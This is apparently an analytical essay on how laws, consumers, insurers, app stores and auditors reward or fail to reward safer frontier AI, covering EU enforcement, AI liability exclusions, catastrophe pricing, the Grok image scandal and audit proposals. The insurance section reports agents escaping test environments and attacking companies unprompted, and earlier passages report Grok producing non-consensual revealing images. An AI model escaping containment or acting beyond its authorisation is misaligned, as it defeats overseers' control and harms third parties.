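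Lifland supports most of the plan but thinks a domestic law can't go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. Amodei would rather protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and data centres, and use some of that lead to slow down at home. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's plan might work without China's cooperation.

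### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires safety tests of frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*). The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review powerful models. The signed order cut this to 30 after objections from industry and from Sacks, as PPC Land reported. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, 2026, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*), but Congress has not enacted it.

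Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader says AI will be a top priority. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects a veto, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be ready to cooperate after voters showed in the election that they were unhappy about AI. For now, California's law is the main binding American rule on frontier models, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January.

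The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, fine them, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For the first year after the duties began, the Commission promised to work with companies that signed the code of practice rather than punish them for not fully complying. It has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is little time to bring a case, and models already on the market in August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

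## Whether customers, insurers and app stores reward safer AI

Because few binding laws cover frontier models, most AI developers will pay for a protective feature only if someone they depend on rewards it. Customers could choose the safer product, insurers could charge its users less, and app stores could reject unsafe rivals. All of them have more reason to act when the harm falls on a customer. A company whose AI agent deletes its database will look for a better agent. But people shown in fake nude images are usually not customers of the company whose model made the images, and neither are the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with a chatbot's help.

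### What consumers choose

Most consumers seem to pick a chatbot without learning much about its safety. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, whom they recruited without mentioning security or privacy. Fourteen chose a tool because it was popular, 12 because it suited their needs and 7 because of its price. Ten of the 14 also took popularity as a sign of good security and privacy. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem he had would be everybody's problem. Similarly, people in the 2017 messaging interviews judged an app's security by its call quality.

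These users showed some concern about security and privacy, and seven of the 21 raised it before the interviewers did. But ten found no usable information about it when choosing a tool, and eight doubted what the companies published. Three later cut back or stopped using a tool, one after learning that other people's ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google searches. The sample is too small for reliable percentages across all users, but the interviews show how choosing a tool can go wrong.

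Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated roughly how much users would pay for some protections. In June 2026, 1,999 American users each chose six times between two hypothetical plans. The plans differed in price, whether company staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained advertising. Zou calculated the value of each feature by dividing its effect on these choices by the effect of a one-dollar difference in price. Users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

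These figures probably overstate what people would pay, because the offers were hypothetical. Only 18 percent of users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Customers put the highest value on keeping their conversations from human review, but such review is one way to catch a user who is planning an attack. A developer that gave customers this privacy could therefore lose a safeguard that protects everybody else.

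People pay for protection when they can be sure of getting it. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid close to the theoretically best price for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, though few real labels can guarantee that. A reputation for safety may bring in more customers without letting a company charge them more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust did not offer significantly more.

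None of these studies measured what people would pay for a chatbot that refuses to help strangers make weapons. Even differences that affect the user directly can be hard to notice. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether they wanted to keep their chatbot, without naming the model, the answers hardly depended on whether it was GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o.

### Businesses and the Pentagon

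Businesses have more to lose from a faulty model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90 percent wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance, so these figures come from an interested party. Despite this reported caution, business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025.

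Businesses that fear malfunctions give developers a reason to make models more reliable. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra fits that pattern. But the surveys covered losses to the business itself, so they don't show that companies would pay extra to protect anyone else.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 came closer to testing that. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same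 day, with limits it described as similar.

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. The next day, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store, and daily uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in April. The dispute probably explains little of that increase, because most of the revenue comes from businesses and was already growing fast because of demand for Claude's coding tools.

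The burst of downloads didn't make Claude a mass-market favourite either. In Zou's survey four months later, 7 percent of users had Claude as their main assistant, against 58 percent for ChatGPT. Yet people who ranked both for trust put Claude first by 59 to 41. Claude's use limits evidently did not drive customers away, but few ChatGPT users had switched to it despite that trust.

The government, by contrast, used its buying power against a safeguard. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington let one form of the supply-chain designation stand while the case continued. A developer with fewer other customers might have given in. Governments can also use their buying power to promote safeguards, by refusing to buy models that lack them.

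### From silent cover to exclusions

Insurers could reward careful companies even when customers can't tell which ones are careful, but they first have to charge for AI risk. A liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses caused by AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. If premiums don't reflect AI risk, a company with well-controlled agents pays the same as one with poorly controlled agents.

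*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies, and they are now doing much the same with AI.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk's definition includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). For some other policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurance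 Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* reported in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use Verisk's forms, but that nobody yet knew how many policies contained them.

Insurers' worries grew when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct instructions. Several insurers, including QBE and Beazley, began reviewing their cyber policies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). It is unclear whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under wording written for human hackers. Insurers have received very few claims so far. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini,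 *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

A blanket exclusion is also a crude way to encourage safety. It gives a company a reason to be careful, since the company bears its own AI losses, but the company stays uninsured whatever safeguards it installs. Under the card networks' liability shift, by contrast, shops could avoid the cost of counterfeit fraud by installing a chip reader.

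### New policies and the standards behind them

Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover openly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the possible combinations. They claimed to cover 53 percent of these and excluded 20 percent, and the rest depended on disputed wording. The paper relies largely on marketing material and treats its count of covered threats as an upper limit.

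Some of the new policies depend on an outside check of the customer's system. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. A good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers helped to found in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and legislators later wrote its standards into law.

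An insurer that sets a standard has a stake in whether the standard works, because it pays when a certified system fails. The laboratories that vendors paid to certify security products had no such stake. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also lists cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers merely to tick boxes. AIUC-1 is too new to show whether AI insurers will do the same. Evidence on whether certified companies have fewer losses than similar uncertified companies would settle the question.

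### Why insurers price small losses better than catastrophes

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will be between roughly 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. It can charge each company $1,000 plus a margin and be fairly sure of covering its costs.

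The insurer can also learn which safeguards work. If half the companies adopt a safeguard that halves their risk, the insurer should see about 25 claims from them and 50 from the rest. A gap that large rarely arises by chance, so after a year or two the insurer can safely offer companies with the safeguard a discount of nearly $500.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a single fault in it costs every one of them $100,000. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in a bad one. The insurer learns little from ten years without a disaster, because the chance of such a run is 90 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent and still 60 percent if the annual risk is 5 percent. The right premium would be five times higher at 5 percent, and the insurer has no claims data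 to show whether a safeguard has reduced the risk.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Three companies' models account for over 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many insurers' customers when one such model fails. A shared fault can be serious even inside one factory, as in Lyons's example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.

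Trout and colleagues hope that technical tests can stand in for missing claims data. An insurer could attack a customer's AI agent in a controlled setting, measure how often it fails, and use the result to set the premium. This should work best for ordinary malfunctions, which testers can provoke many times. In the same report, they concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. They also estimate that private insurers could just about cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover above that.

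AI developers carry little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. EconoFact notes that Anthropic was reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A company that insures itself still has a reason to avoid ordinary lawsuits, but no outside insurer inspects its safeguards.

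Self-insurance also fails for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion causes $500 billion of damage, at least 96 percent of the loss falls on the victims or the taxpayer, and liability gives the developer little reason to prevent that part of it.

Trout thinks insurance could do the most good for catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent them. When an accident hurts customers, the company already loses sales, so an insurer adds less. Insurance can also make matters worse, because a company that no longer bears its losses may take less care. The insurer has to outweigh that effect through inspections, policy conditions and prices that reflect each company's risk.

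Trout doesn't expect suitable catastrophe insurance to appear without a mandate. Trout proposes a law requiring leading developers to buy it, ideally from a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to watch them. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer it wholly owned. So even for supporters of regulation by insurance, covering the harms that matter most to outsiders requires a mandate first.

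### Grok and the gatekeepers

App stores can refuse a risky app without having to price the risk, and a scandal at the start of 2026 tested whether they would. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The people in the photographs had not consented, and many had probably never used Grok.

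Apple and Google both ban sexual exploitation in their app stores. On 9 January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok until xAI fixed the problem, but both apps stayed available. If either company pressed xAI privately, this was not publicly known at the time. xAI first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, so payment companies were now helping to collect money for the feature. No large card network publicly cut X off, and no large cloud provider announced it was dropping xAI's models. A cloud provider would have had limited power anyway, since xAI runs its own data centres.

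Governments moved faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in the UK and California opened investigations. On 14 January xAI said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Bad publicity was also mounting, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to regulators, though the visible threats came from them.

App stores and payment companies were stricter with smaller businesses. Later that month the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could digitally undress people. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, and Google suspended some. Earlier, in May 2025, pressure from payment companies had led Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, to ban models designed to imitate real people.

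Apple loses almost nothing by removing an obscure app, but removing X would have angered millions of users and a powerful owner whose companies were already suing Apple over how it treated their apps. Apple did impose its tracking prompt on Meta, a much larger company, but that rule also benefited Apple. The Grok case suggests that a gatekeeper's written rules poorly predict what it will do when the offender is large and the victims are not its customers.

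### Privacy seals and AI audits

Four of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted independent evaluations of AI companies, and one compared these to organic food certification. Such a certificate could inform buyers about quality they can't see for themselves, but only if the certifier is strict.

A safety seal can mislead customers if the company that issues it checks too little. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. Using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites that visitors have reason to doubt gain the most from a seal, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. In 2014 it settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.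 Sites with a seal from the stricter BBBOnLine programme were slightly more trustworthy than average.

AI assurance could develop the same problem, because a developer with something to hide can look for a lenient firm to check its systems. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that more than 500 firms in the UK alone now offer such checks, but few if any are accredited by the national body.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much stricter check, in which outside auditors would verify a leading developer's safety and security claims using non-public information, such as training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally before release. Their findings would expire once the system had changed enough to make the findings unreliable. To stop companies from seeking out lenient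 auditors, the proposal includes standard terms of engagement and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, where auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even a favourable audit can't rule out that a determined company misled its auditors.

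Brundage and colleagues doubt that market demand alone will make such audits common. Both of their recommendations for speeding up adoption are for governments, which they want to settle whether insurers may exclude AI losses and to build audits into public purchasing, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence. Developers that refused audits could then lose government sales, but most private customers have little reason to penalise them in the same way. If an audit finds that a model gives wrong answers, a bank will probably buy another. If it finds that the model is unusually helpful to people planning a biological attack, the bank shares that danger with everyone else, and the model may still be the best one for its work.
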